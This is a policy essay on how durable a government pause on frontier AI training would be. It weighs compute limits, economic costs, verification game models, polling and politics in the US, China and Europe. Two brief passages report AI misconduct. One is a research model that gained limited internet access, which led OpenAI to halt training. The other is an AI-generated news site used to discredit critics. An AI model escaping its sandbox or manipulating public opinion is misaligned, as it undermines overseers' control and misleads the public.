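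A limit on computing power would also have to tighten. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by 3 to 60 times a year. If a government set the limit at a tenth of what a dangerous model needs, better methods would use up that margin in about two years at the slower rate and in less than seven months at the faster one. Restrictions on research might slow this, but the government would probably have to ask companies to give up more than they had first agreed to.

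### Stopping training costs less than withdrawing models

If only training stops, users keep the models they have but lose future improvements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people gain 100 a year from existing models and that new ones would have raised this by 30% a year. With a halt on training, they would lose nothing in the first year, 30 in the second and 186 in the fifth, or about 400 over five years. If existing models were withdrawn too, they would lose 100 in the first year and about 900 over the five years.

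The difference between withdrawing a model and halting training is greatest at the start, when a government most needs support. Users would notice a withdrawal the same day, whereas nobody can say what a model that was never trained would have done for them. But the cost of a training halt rises every year, so legislators may find a halt much easier to adopt than to renew.

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh 2026) reports that in June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. The episode shows that a government can act quickly against a few companies, but the withdrawal was too short to test whether users would tolerate a long one.

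Governments that wait too long to restrict training might have to restrict inference as well. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can copy it, and no one knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. Governments would then have to monitor even small groups of chips. If they could not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would also end the economic benefit of ordinary models.

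### Who would pay

During a training halt, developers could keep selling existing models and would save the money they now spend building new ones. Their investors, however, bought in expecting growth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and speaks of a potential market worth 30 trillion dollars. A halt would also roughly preserve the companies' current ranking. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The leading company, like the United States in nuclear testing, may have the least to lose from stopping.

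Chip makers depend more directly on expansion. Under a training limit they could still sell chips for inference, but under Slotkin's plan they would lose data-centre business at home and customers in China. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the largest chip maker, publicly opposed a slowdown. According to Olson's theory, a few large firms with this much at stake will fight hard against restraint.

Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect about $500 billion in combined capital spending that year, much of it for AI. The buildings and chips would keep some value under a halt, but the companies bought them expecting to run better models on them. Anyone whose pension fund holds shares in these companies is exposed too. A fund with 60% of its money in shares, and a third of those in AI-related companies, would lose 5% of its value if the AI-related shares fell by a quarter.

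A fall of that size has just happened without a halt. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributes the worst day to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Nobody can say how much of the fall came from the prospect of restraint, but a government that announced a halt now would probably get the blame for much of it anyway.

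Construction and energy workers would lose little from a training limit as long as companies kept building data centres for inference. They would lose work at once under the bill described in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026), which would stop new AI data centres until national safeguards exist. These workers have unions, as Spain's miners did, but most jobs on a site end when construction finishes, so it would be hard to list who had lost what. Some towns would welcome the halt. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the midterms.

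The armed forces could keep their current AI models but would give up the next ones, and a treaty might require them to admit inspectors. Barnett expects governments to resist a count of the chips in secret military data centres, although exempting those centres would leave rivals unable to trust the limit. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their missile sites, but AI chips are easier to hide than missiles and have many more civilian uses.

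Restraint would also benefit people whose wages are at stake, a group mostly absent from the nuclear and ozone cases. A 2025 report from Sanders's office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. If workers believe even a fraction of that, they have a personal reason to defend a halt, which people outside the CFC industry never had when CFCs were restricted.

### How the choice could close

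Barnett, who works at a research institute that favours a halt, argues that governments could later want to stop AI but no longer be politically able to. As businesses, armies and households build AI into what they do, it becomes easier to see what they would lose through restraint. Investors commit money on the assumption that progress will continue. People may also come to support further development because AI does dangerous jobs, helps to find treatments or keeps them company.

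Developers would meanwhile become richer and more powerful. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint and perhaps use their own systems to persuade the public. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. Barnett thinks governments could reverse the companies' influence but would find dependence much harder to undo.

The argument resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, with data centres in place of houses. The government would have to convince investors early that it will not protect what they build. Barnett more modestly advises governments to track chips, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and talk to rivals, which would cost little now and keep the option of restraint open.

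Dependence on AI is a weaker obstacle to a training limit than it seems, because people depend on the models they already use. A hospital that relies on an existing model loses nothing when a developer cancels its successor. The harder case is a model that people depend on and that proves dangerous, because the government would then have to restrict a service that people could not easily do without. The world depended on CFCs in 1987 and governments still phased them out, but they could give people ten years or more to replace their refrigerators. Governments might not have that much time to restrict a dangerous model.

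### A pause with a shrinking margin

Even a pause that both sides honour could become harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, close to Finke's figure of seven months for the American lead over China. If the leader stops alone, the follower catches up in 12 months and then passes it. Catching up takes that long because about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

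In a joint pause neither side improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly broke the pause later would start with more chips and catch up sooner. The leader would have 12 months to respond if the follower cheated at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.74 months if it cheated after two.

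Gan then asks when each country would still prefer to comply. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to a country, cheating without a timely discovery is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If inspectors would find a cheat at an average rate of m times a month and the other side has w months to respond, the chance that they are too late is e^(−mw). Complying is the better choice if

2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2e^(−mw), which requires mw ≥ 0.383

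Inspection costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.0556. The time to respond must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, and it falls below that after 18.9 months of pause. Halving the cost of inspection would let the pause last 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start.

These dates rest on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and small changes in the assumptions shift them considerably. If computing power doubled every three months, the limit would come at 10.9 months. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, it would come at 25.5 months. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates because it follows from the growth in chips alone.

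The inspections needed to deter cheating cost 0.86 at the start of the pause and 1.80 after two years, in the same units as the payoffs. A government would find this increase awkward to defend at home. Ministers would have to ask for about twice the money while the rival appeared no closer than before, and they could not point to a violation because the inspections would be meant to prevent one.

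Letting companies keep building data centres would be the easiest concession to industry. It would protect chip makers, builders and shareholders, and so reduce opposition to the pause, but the added chips would shorten the time to respond. If both countries stopped adding computing power, that time would stay at 12 months in Gan's model, but the cost would fall on chip makers, builders and shareholders, whom a training limit alone would spare. An American ban on new data centres would not be enough, because the response time depends most on the follower's chips.

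Finke's treaty would last five years, more than three times as long as the longest pause Gan's main example can support. Countries would have to give four months' notice to withdraw, a period based on the shortest time in which anyone has built a large data centre. In Gan's model, a country that had to wait out that notice before responding to a secret advance would need 10.89 months of warning. Interpolating between the published figures gives a limit of about four months for such a pause. A treaty could avoid this by letting a country restart as soon as inspectors confirmed a breach.

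### Companies that stopped themselves

Developers have promised restraint for years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them.

OpenAI has since paused at least some of its work. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the 18th of that month. It released a new model, Astra, on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained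 limited access to the internet. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains such models without a live internet connection and can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order.

Both pauses count as restraint because the company could have continued, but neither lasted long enough for a rival to overtake it. They show that a developer can withstand a two-week pause. A longer one would require its competitors to pause too, which competition law makes hard to arrange.

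On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, responded favourably. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

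The subscribers have a serious point, whatever the courts decide. Companies that agree to delay better products can save money and keep prices up, and they would claim the same motives whether or not they were sincere. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The suit also lets a few users and their lawyers contest a cost that millions of subscribers would not organise against.

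If the law required every developer to stop, they would not need an agreement with each other. Such a requirement might take new legislation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that the governance expert Nuala O'Connor doubts any legal mechanism now exists for an industry-wide pause.

### The case that restraint would cost more than it saves

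David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that a regulator would make new models wait in long queues and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling such a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. His argument applies more strongly to a halt than to a delay.

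Delayed medicine may be the greatest harm from restraint. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 3 million more deaths. A supporter of restraint can reply that 3 million is about 0.04% of the world's population, so a pause that cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points would save more lives than were lost to the delay. Both the share of deaths AI would prevent and the amount a pause would reduce extinction risk are unknown. The reply also fails if the pause only postpones the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger depends on how people build AI, which implies that a delay is worth having only if they use it to build AI more safely.

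Restraint on frontier AI could reduce growth far more than any of the historical cases did. If better models would have added one percentage point a year to American growth, a five-year halt would leave the economy about 5% smaller, a loss of roughly 1.6 trillion dollars a year, or 4,600 dollars for each resident. Per person, European restrictions on GM crops cost less than 2 euros and Germany's nuclear exit cost 36 to 96 euros. The one-point figure is an assumption, and existing models would supply part of the growth anyway.

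Gan's model gives some support to the fear of losing the lead. In its deliberately pessimistic scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. A rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling makes the leader's AI safer but raises the overall chance to 97%, because the follower catches up just when the models are most dangerous. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, lowers the chance to 29%. But that result assumes the first country to finish can stop the other's AI from causing a catastrophe. Without that assumption, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

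Amodei would accept a verifiable pause that was "truly global" and included China, but he thinks such a pause is unlikely. Instead, he proposes that democracies slow down while restricting chip exports, tightening security in their laboratories and preventing rivals from training on the outputs of American models. In Gan's model, halving what the follower learns from the leader lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Each measure would therefore allow a pause to last one to three months longer, and export controls would cost chip makers sales.

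## Trust, insurance and stability in the United States, China and Europe

American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the most capable AI models, so a long pause would have to hold in both countries. European governments have much less development to stop and would mostly decide which foreign models to allow. Domestic conditions differ enough that a pause could fail for a different reason in each place.

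### What Americans say about slowing down

Most Americans want tighter control of AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults in late September, 91% thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI, and 73% were concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In a poll taken the same week, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

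Americans have little confidence in the people who would have to restrain AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 17% told Pew in September 2025 that they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten trust neither party on AI, and that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats think their own party would handle it better. In Fairbrother's European experiment, people with low political trust were the ones who withdrew support once a question mentioned a cost. If Americans behave the same way, a halt to AI development could begin with a large majority and lose it quickly.

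Support for a halt also depends on the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters online to choose between pairs of policies, including a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Other polls set restraint against the risk of falling behind China, including one of 2,702 registered voters described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) and a Politico poll quoted in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

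| Poll | What people had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% for, 9% against |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
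| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Slowing down and perhaps falling behind, to reduce the risk to humanity | Split |

Support for the ban fell by two-thirds when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. Many of the people who chose the ban over no regulation probably wanted rules more than a halt. Strict testing rules from Congress would satisfy many of them and leave far fewer people calling for a pause.

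Mentioning China changes some people's views on AI, but usually not most. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points after people considered the threat of a Chinese lead, but only to 33%. Voters accept stricter rules at some risk to the American lead, but are divided on slowing down and possibly falling behind. Many may not think the United States is ahead. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in AI and only 12% think the United States is.

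None of these questions mentioned a personal sacrifice, such as a smaller pension fund or a later cure. The closest test is Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, which set two replies against the argument that building more data centres creates jobs and keeps the country competitive with China. The reply that called for building them in a way that protects consumers won by 44 points, while the reply that called for slowing or stopping construction won by only 4.

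Distrust of the industry could still help a halt last. Voters would hear about its costs mainly from developers and investors, and three-quarters of Americans do not trust the developers' leaders. European shoppers similarly discounted what seed companies told them about genetically modified (GM) crops. But Europeans did not have to give up anything they were already using, whereas a halt that hurt the stock market would affect many American households whether or not they believed the companies.

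### American unemployment insurance

States run most of American unemployment insurance, so the amount and length of benefits vary, though they usually last up to 26 weeks. Nearly three-quarters of unemployed people do not apply, many because they think they are ineligible, according to *AI job disruption is here* (Munis, 2026). Nearly four in ten recipients use up their benefits before they find work, according to *It's taking longer to find a new job after losing one* (Horsley, 2026). If both figures applied to the same hundred unemployed people, and every applicant received benefits, only about 15 would have benefits until they found a job.

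Senate Democrats introduced a bill on 23 October to prepare unemployment insurance for job losses from AI. It would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers and pay benefits for up to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that very large job losses would require other policies as well.

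The bill would do little to sustain a pause on frontier training, because a pause would put few people out of work. The bill might even weaken demand for a pause. About eight in ten Americans want the government to make protecting workers a priority in its AI policy, and some of them would have less reason to want AI slowed down if losing a job were less frightening. The effect could be small, since the worried Spanish workers in Gallego's survey wanted technology to slow down but did not want larger benefits. Better insurance would also not reassure people whose main fear is that AI will escape human control.

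### Congress, the president and the states

President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain from it. On 29 September he announced that AI companies had agreed to police their own safety. They promised to let third parties assess their models and to tighten their internal controls, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that, as the Senate entered its last week before the midterm elections, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a weak one on AI's electricity costs.

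Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Two Democrats and a Republican are starting a House caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek. Senator Slotkin wants a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. The atomic energy committee gave a few members deep knowledge of a new technology, but it also championed nuclear power until Congress abolished the committee in 1977. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, doubts that Congress will regulate an industry whose political committees pay for campaigns.

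A pause would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. In 1992, senators who wanted to halt nuclear tests got past a reluctant president by attaching the halt to a spending bill he needed, and the new majority could try the same with AI. However, those senators had 68 votes from both parties, and the Soviet Union had already stopped testing. Voters in the two parties now agree about testing AI but not about its pace. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 72% of both Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Germany's nuclear exit lasted once both main parties had voted for it, which suggests that a testing requirement would be more likely than a halt to survive a change of government.

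The states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, with fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

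None of these laws stops a company from training a larger model. New York's law covers developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The laws matter more for the information they produce, because a government that wanted to impose a pause would need to know who was training what and whether anything had gone wrong.

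Federal politicians have tried to override state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal state laws, but an act of Congress could override them all.

Both sides of this dispute can cite polls. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by the technology industry group TechNet, 75% of voters wanted a single national policy on AI development. In the AI Policy Institute survey, only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. These results are compatible because voters can want one national policy and still want states to act until it exists, which was the most popular answer in the second survey.

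In 1978, universities lobbied for a federal law to override local rules on recombinant DNA, but Congress did not pass one. Biotechnology firms came to value the rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for being settled. AI developers are less likely to come to value state laws in this way, because they sell in every state and cannot choose one set of rules. They have more reason to seek a single federal law, and might accept fairly strict terms to get one.

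### Making an American restraint last

Political stability, meaning how durable policies are, is the weakest of the three conditions in the United States. The only national restraint on frontier AI is a promise that companies can legally abandon. Trust in the government is also very low, but the moratorium on nuclear testing and the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals both lasted through long periods of low trust.

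Congress could make a restraint more durable by putting it in a statute with a review date. Legislators will sometimes vote for a limited measure when they would reject a permanent one. The Senate approved a conditional halt to nuclear testing in 1992 but rejected an open-ended test ban treaty in 1999. Congress has renewed its suspension of funding for embryo research every year since 1996, and the Swiss parliament has extended its moratorium on GM crops five times.

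Those renewals were easy because the cost of keeping the restraint barely changed from one vote to the next, whereas the cost of a halt on AI training would grow. It therefore matters a great deal what happens to the law if Congress does not act by the review date. If the law expires unless Congress renews it, opponents need only delay a vote. If it continues unless Congress repeals it, supporters have that advantage, as European governments did when they wanted to keep GM crops out of their fields. The second kind of law would last longer but be harder to drop if the danger proved smaller than people feared.

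Compensation agreed in advance might reduce opposition from developers. The laboratories that design American nuclear weapons accepted a halt to testing when the government promised to fund other work, and Spain's coal miners accepted the closure of their mines once they knew the terms. For AI, governments might offer developers long contracts for safety research, run on the chips that would otherwise have been used for training. This would keep researchers employed and give the companies something to lose if the halt ended.

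The main objection to compensating developers is the cost. Covering a tenth of the roughly 500 billion dollars that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest in 2026 would cost about 50 billion, 1.5 times what a House committee has authorised for the whole nuclear weapons agency in 2027. Investors would also ask for their expected profits, which nobody can measure and developers would have reason to exaggerate. The government gave CFC producers free allowances that it later had to tax, because the limits on production had raised prices. Many voters would resent paying companies whose leaders they distrust.

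Independent verification has the most public support of these remedies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trust independent experts, outside government and industry, to regulate AI. Surveys that offered different choices got different results. A Harvard and Harris poll found 74% of voters in favour of a bipartisan government agency, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), while Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports little agreement on who should be in charge. People do not want the companies to regulate AI alone. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review.

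The yearly assessments of American warheads have helped protect the testing moratorium, although the laboratory directors who make them have a conflict of interest. AI auditors would have a similar conflict if developers chose and paid them. Verification has been less useful for ending a restriction than for sustaining one. The European Food Safety Authority repeatedly gave favourable opinions on GM crops, but most governments still voted against planting them.

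### How China protects jobs from AI

Chinese courts and officials have slowed some uses of AI. In 2025 a court ruled for a worker named Liu, whom a Beijing company had replaced with an automated system. It held that a company must first try to change the worker's contract, provide retraining or find another post, according to Scanlon's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026). Beijing's labour bureau published the decision as a "model case" for similar disputes. In late April 2026 a court ruled that an AI firm could not dismiss an employee just because it had automated his role, Carl Benedikt Frey writes in The Korea Times.

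Self-driving taxis have met the same resistance. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict Baidu's driverless service. The authorities then froze the company's expansion into other cities and approvals for its new vehicles for several months. In 2026 regulators reportedly suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide after many robotaxis failed at once in Wuhan. That suspension is weaker evidence of a policy to protect jobs, because a mass failure would be a good reason to suspend licences anywhere. An industry representative also told Scanlon that Meituan, the largest food delivery platform, had limited its use of delivery vehicles under government pressure to protect its couriers.

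Scanlon and Frey explain these decisions differently. Scanlon, of the Center for a New American Security, argues that the Communist Party depends on a tacit bargain in which people accept one-party rule in exchange for rising living standards. Officials fear protests and strikes, so they respond to complaints. Frey puts more weight on the weak safety net, arguing that the government protects jobs because it can offer little to workers who lose them. China's public social spending is only about 10% of its economy, less than half the average for rich countries. Hundreds of millions of rural migrants have weaker rights to public services in the cities where they work, and few unemployed people receive benefits.

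If China builds a better welfare system, Frey would expect workers to accept automation more readily and the government to stop obstructing it. On Scanlon's account, the government would still be cautious, because benefits cannot replace the prospect of a better life. China's youth unemployment rate was 16.9% in March 2026, and benefits alone would not give unemployed young people the careers they had expected.

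Chinese policymakers have begun to discuss the gap. Liu Qingfeng, founder of the technology company iFlytek and a member of the national legislature, has proposed an insurance fund for workers whose jobs AI threatens. Cai Fang, a leading labour economist, wants Beijing to consider a universal basic income and to subsidise work such as the performing arts. The government has asked officials to assess the employment risks of AI, but it also wants 70% of key sectors to use AI by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

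### Why this reveals little about training

None of these measures limited the training of AI models. A ruling that protects an office worker does not reduce the number of chips a developer can use, and keeping robotaxis off a city's streets does not slow the research behind them. Taxi drivers can see robotaxis taking their fares, but nobody loses a job on the day a company finishes training a model, so training gives people no obvious occasion to protest.

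Slower adoption of AI could leave developers with less income to spend on training, but the Chinese state could make up the difference for companies it considers strategic. The rulings show that the leadership will give up some of the gains from AI when it fears unrest. It might also restrict the most powerful models if it came to see them as a threat to its own control, but a dispute over driverless taxis is poor evidence that it would do so while competing with the United States.

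Where jobs are concerned, social insurance is China's weakest condition. Strengthening it would probably help AI spread, but would do little to support a limit on AI training. Such a limit would depend more on whether anyone could hold the leadership to it. The regime is secure and can act quickly, but it can also reverse its decisions quickly. In the summer of 2021, for example, regulators stopped approving new video games, and in April 2022 they resumed without asking the legislature. The Soviet leaders Khrushchev and Gorbachev each ended a nuclear test moratorium they had begun, and no one at home could stop them.

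The Chinese public seems unlikely to press hard for restraint. About 68% of people in China trust AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026), while trust is low in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. People in a one-party state may be cautious about what they tell pollsters, but the gap is large.

Foreign verification could partly replace the domestic checks that China lacks. It would also affect opinion in the United States, where 74% of people in the America's New Majority Project survey did not trust the Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. As a precedent, the Chinese government cracked down on illegal CFC-11 after foreign monitors traced it to eastern China.

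In the CFC case, the government was stopping small workshops from breaking a rule it wanted to keep, but a secret training run might be the government's own. CFCs also drift across borders, where other countries can detect them by sampling the air. Training runs cannot be detected this way, so inspectors would need access to data centres, including military ones. By October 2026 the United States and China had begun talks about visits to nuclear sites. These talks might make access to data centres easier to discuss, but they have not yet settled the older dispute over small nuclear tests.

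Payment also helped persuade China to close its CFC plants. A similar offer on AI might include chips or access to medical models. American export controls instead restrict China's access to chips, and lifting them would reduce the US lead that makes a pause tolerable to American politicians.

### Europe has less to stop

European governments would lose less by halting frontier training than the United States or China would. France's Mistral is the best-known developer in the EU, but its models trail those of the leading American companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent could move the work. Europe also has stronger social insurance than either country. France, for example, spends about 30% of its national income on public social protection, three times China's share.

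A European halt would also achieve little by itself. Europe could keep GM crops out of its own fields whatever American farmers did, but a dangerous AI model trained in California could harm Europeans just as much even if France had stopped training its own. The Tony Blair Institute argues that frontier development will continue whatever a single country does, and that governments should avoid bans and moratoria. It has received large donations from the founder of Oracle, which sells data-centre services, but its argument against a halt is sound if only Europe stops.

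Europe's more important decision would be whether to refuse a foreign model it considered dangerous. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and it places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. GM crops need official approval before they go on sale, so divisions between governments kept them off the market. An AI model needs no such approval, so the same divisions would leave it on sale and make a ban harder to achieve.

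Lawmakers have also been willing to postpone parts of the act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Companies had complained about compliance costs, and the necessary technical standards were not ready. The delay does not change the duties of developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, so it does not directly weaken restraint on frontier AI.

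The delay may still give companies less reason to prepare for later deadlines. A firm that spent money to comply on time gains nothing over one that waited, as American manufacturers complained when the government loosened its limits on HFC refrigerants. But lawmakers kept the rules, and repealing them would take the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments.

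Britain has fewer such protections, because any government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal its predecessor's laws, and Andy Burnham is the seventh prime minister to hold office since the start of 2016. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so for now a successor would have no statute to repeal. An international agreement would give later governments a reason to hesitate before reversing course, but the proposed Manchester Compact may not be legally binding.

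### Public trust in Europe

Trust is the weakest condition in Europe as a whole. In the EU's Eurobarometer survey of spring 2025, 36% of people trusted their national government, while 52% trusted the EU. In Britain, only 12% of people told the 2024 British Social Attitudes survey that they usually trusted governments to put the country ahead of their own party.

Europeans are wary of AI too. In Britain, 45% of adults see it as a risk to society and 16% as an opportunity, the Tony Blair Institute reports. Hundreds of people joined an anti-AI march in London in February 2026, whereas the same organisers had drawn a few dozen the year before. This wariness can help a government impose a restriction, but withdrawing a model that people already used at work would cause visible disruption the same day, and ministers would then need voters to believe their account of the danger.

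To raise trust, the institute proposes creating bodies to test and certify AI, and improving public services with AI so that people see governments using it well. This might work, but people who relied on AI for health care or benefits would lose more if the government had to withdraw a model. The institute cites the decline of nuclear power as a warning against hasty restrictions, but that decline also shows how long public distrust can hold a technology back.

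Citizens' panels, in which ordinary people study a question and advise the government, are another way to build trust. The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, helped the city council end its moratorium on recombinant DNA research in a way that residents largely accepted. A panel on AI might be most useful when the government wants to lift restrictions, because voters who distrust regulators will also doubt them when they say a danger has passed, and might be more willing to believe people like themselves.

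Other panels have disappointed their participants. Britain's government held a national debate on GM crops in 2003, with hundreds of local meetings, and most participants were hostile to the crops. A smaller group, recruited to reflect the wider public, became more wary as its members learned more. Ministers still approved a GM maize the following March, but the manufacturer dropped it within weeks because of the conditions attached. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without a filter". The resulting law weakened or left out many of them, and the members gave the government poor marks.

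A government should therefore convene a panel only if it is prepared to follow the advice, including advice to let development continue. The Cambridge board judged one kind of laboratory in one city, whereas a panel on frontier AI would have to judge models that improve several times a year, and the developers would hold most of the evidence.
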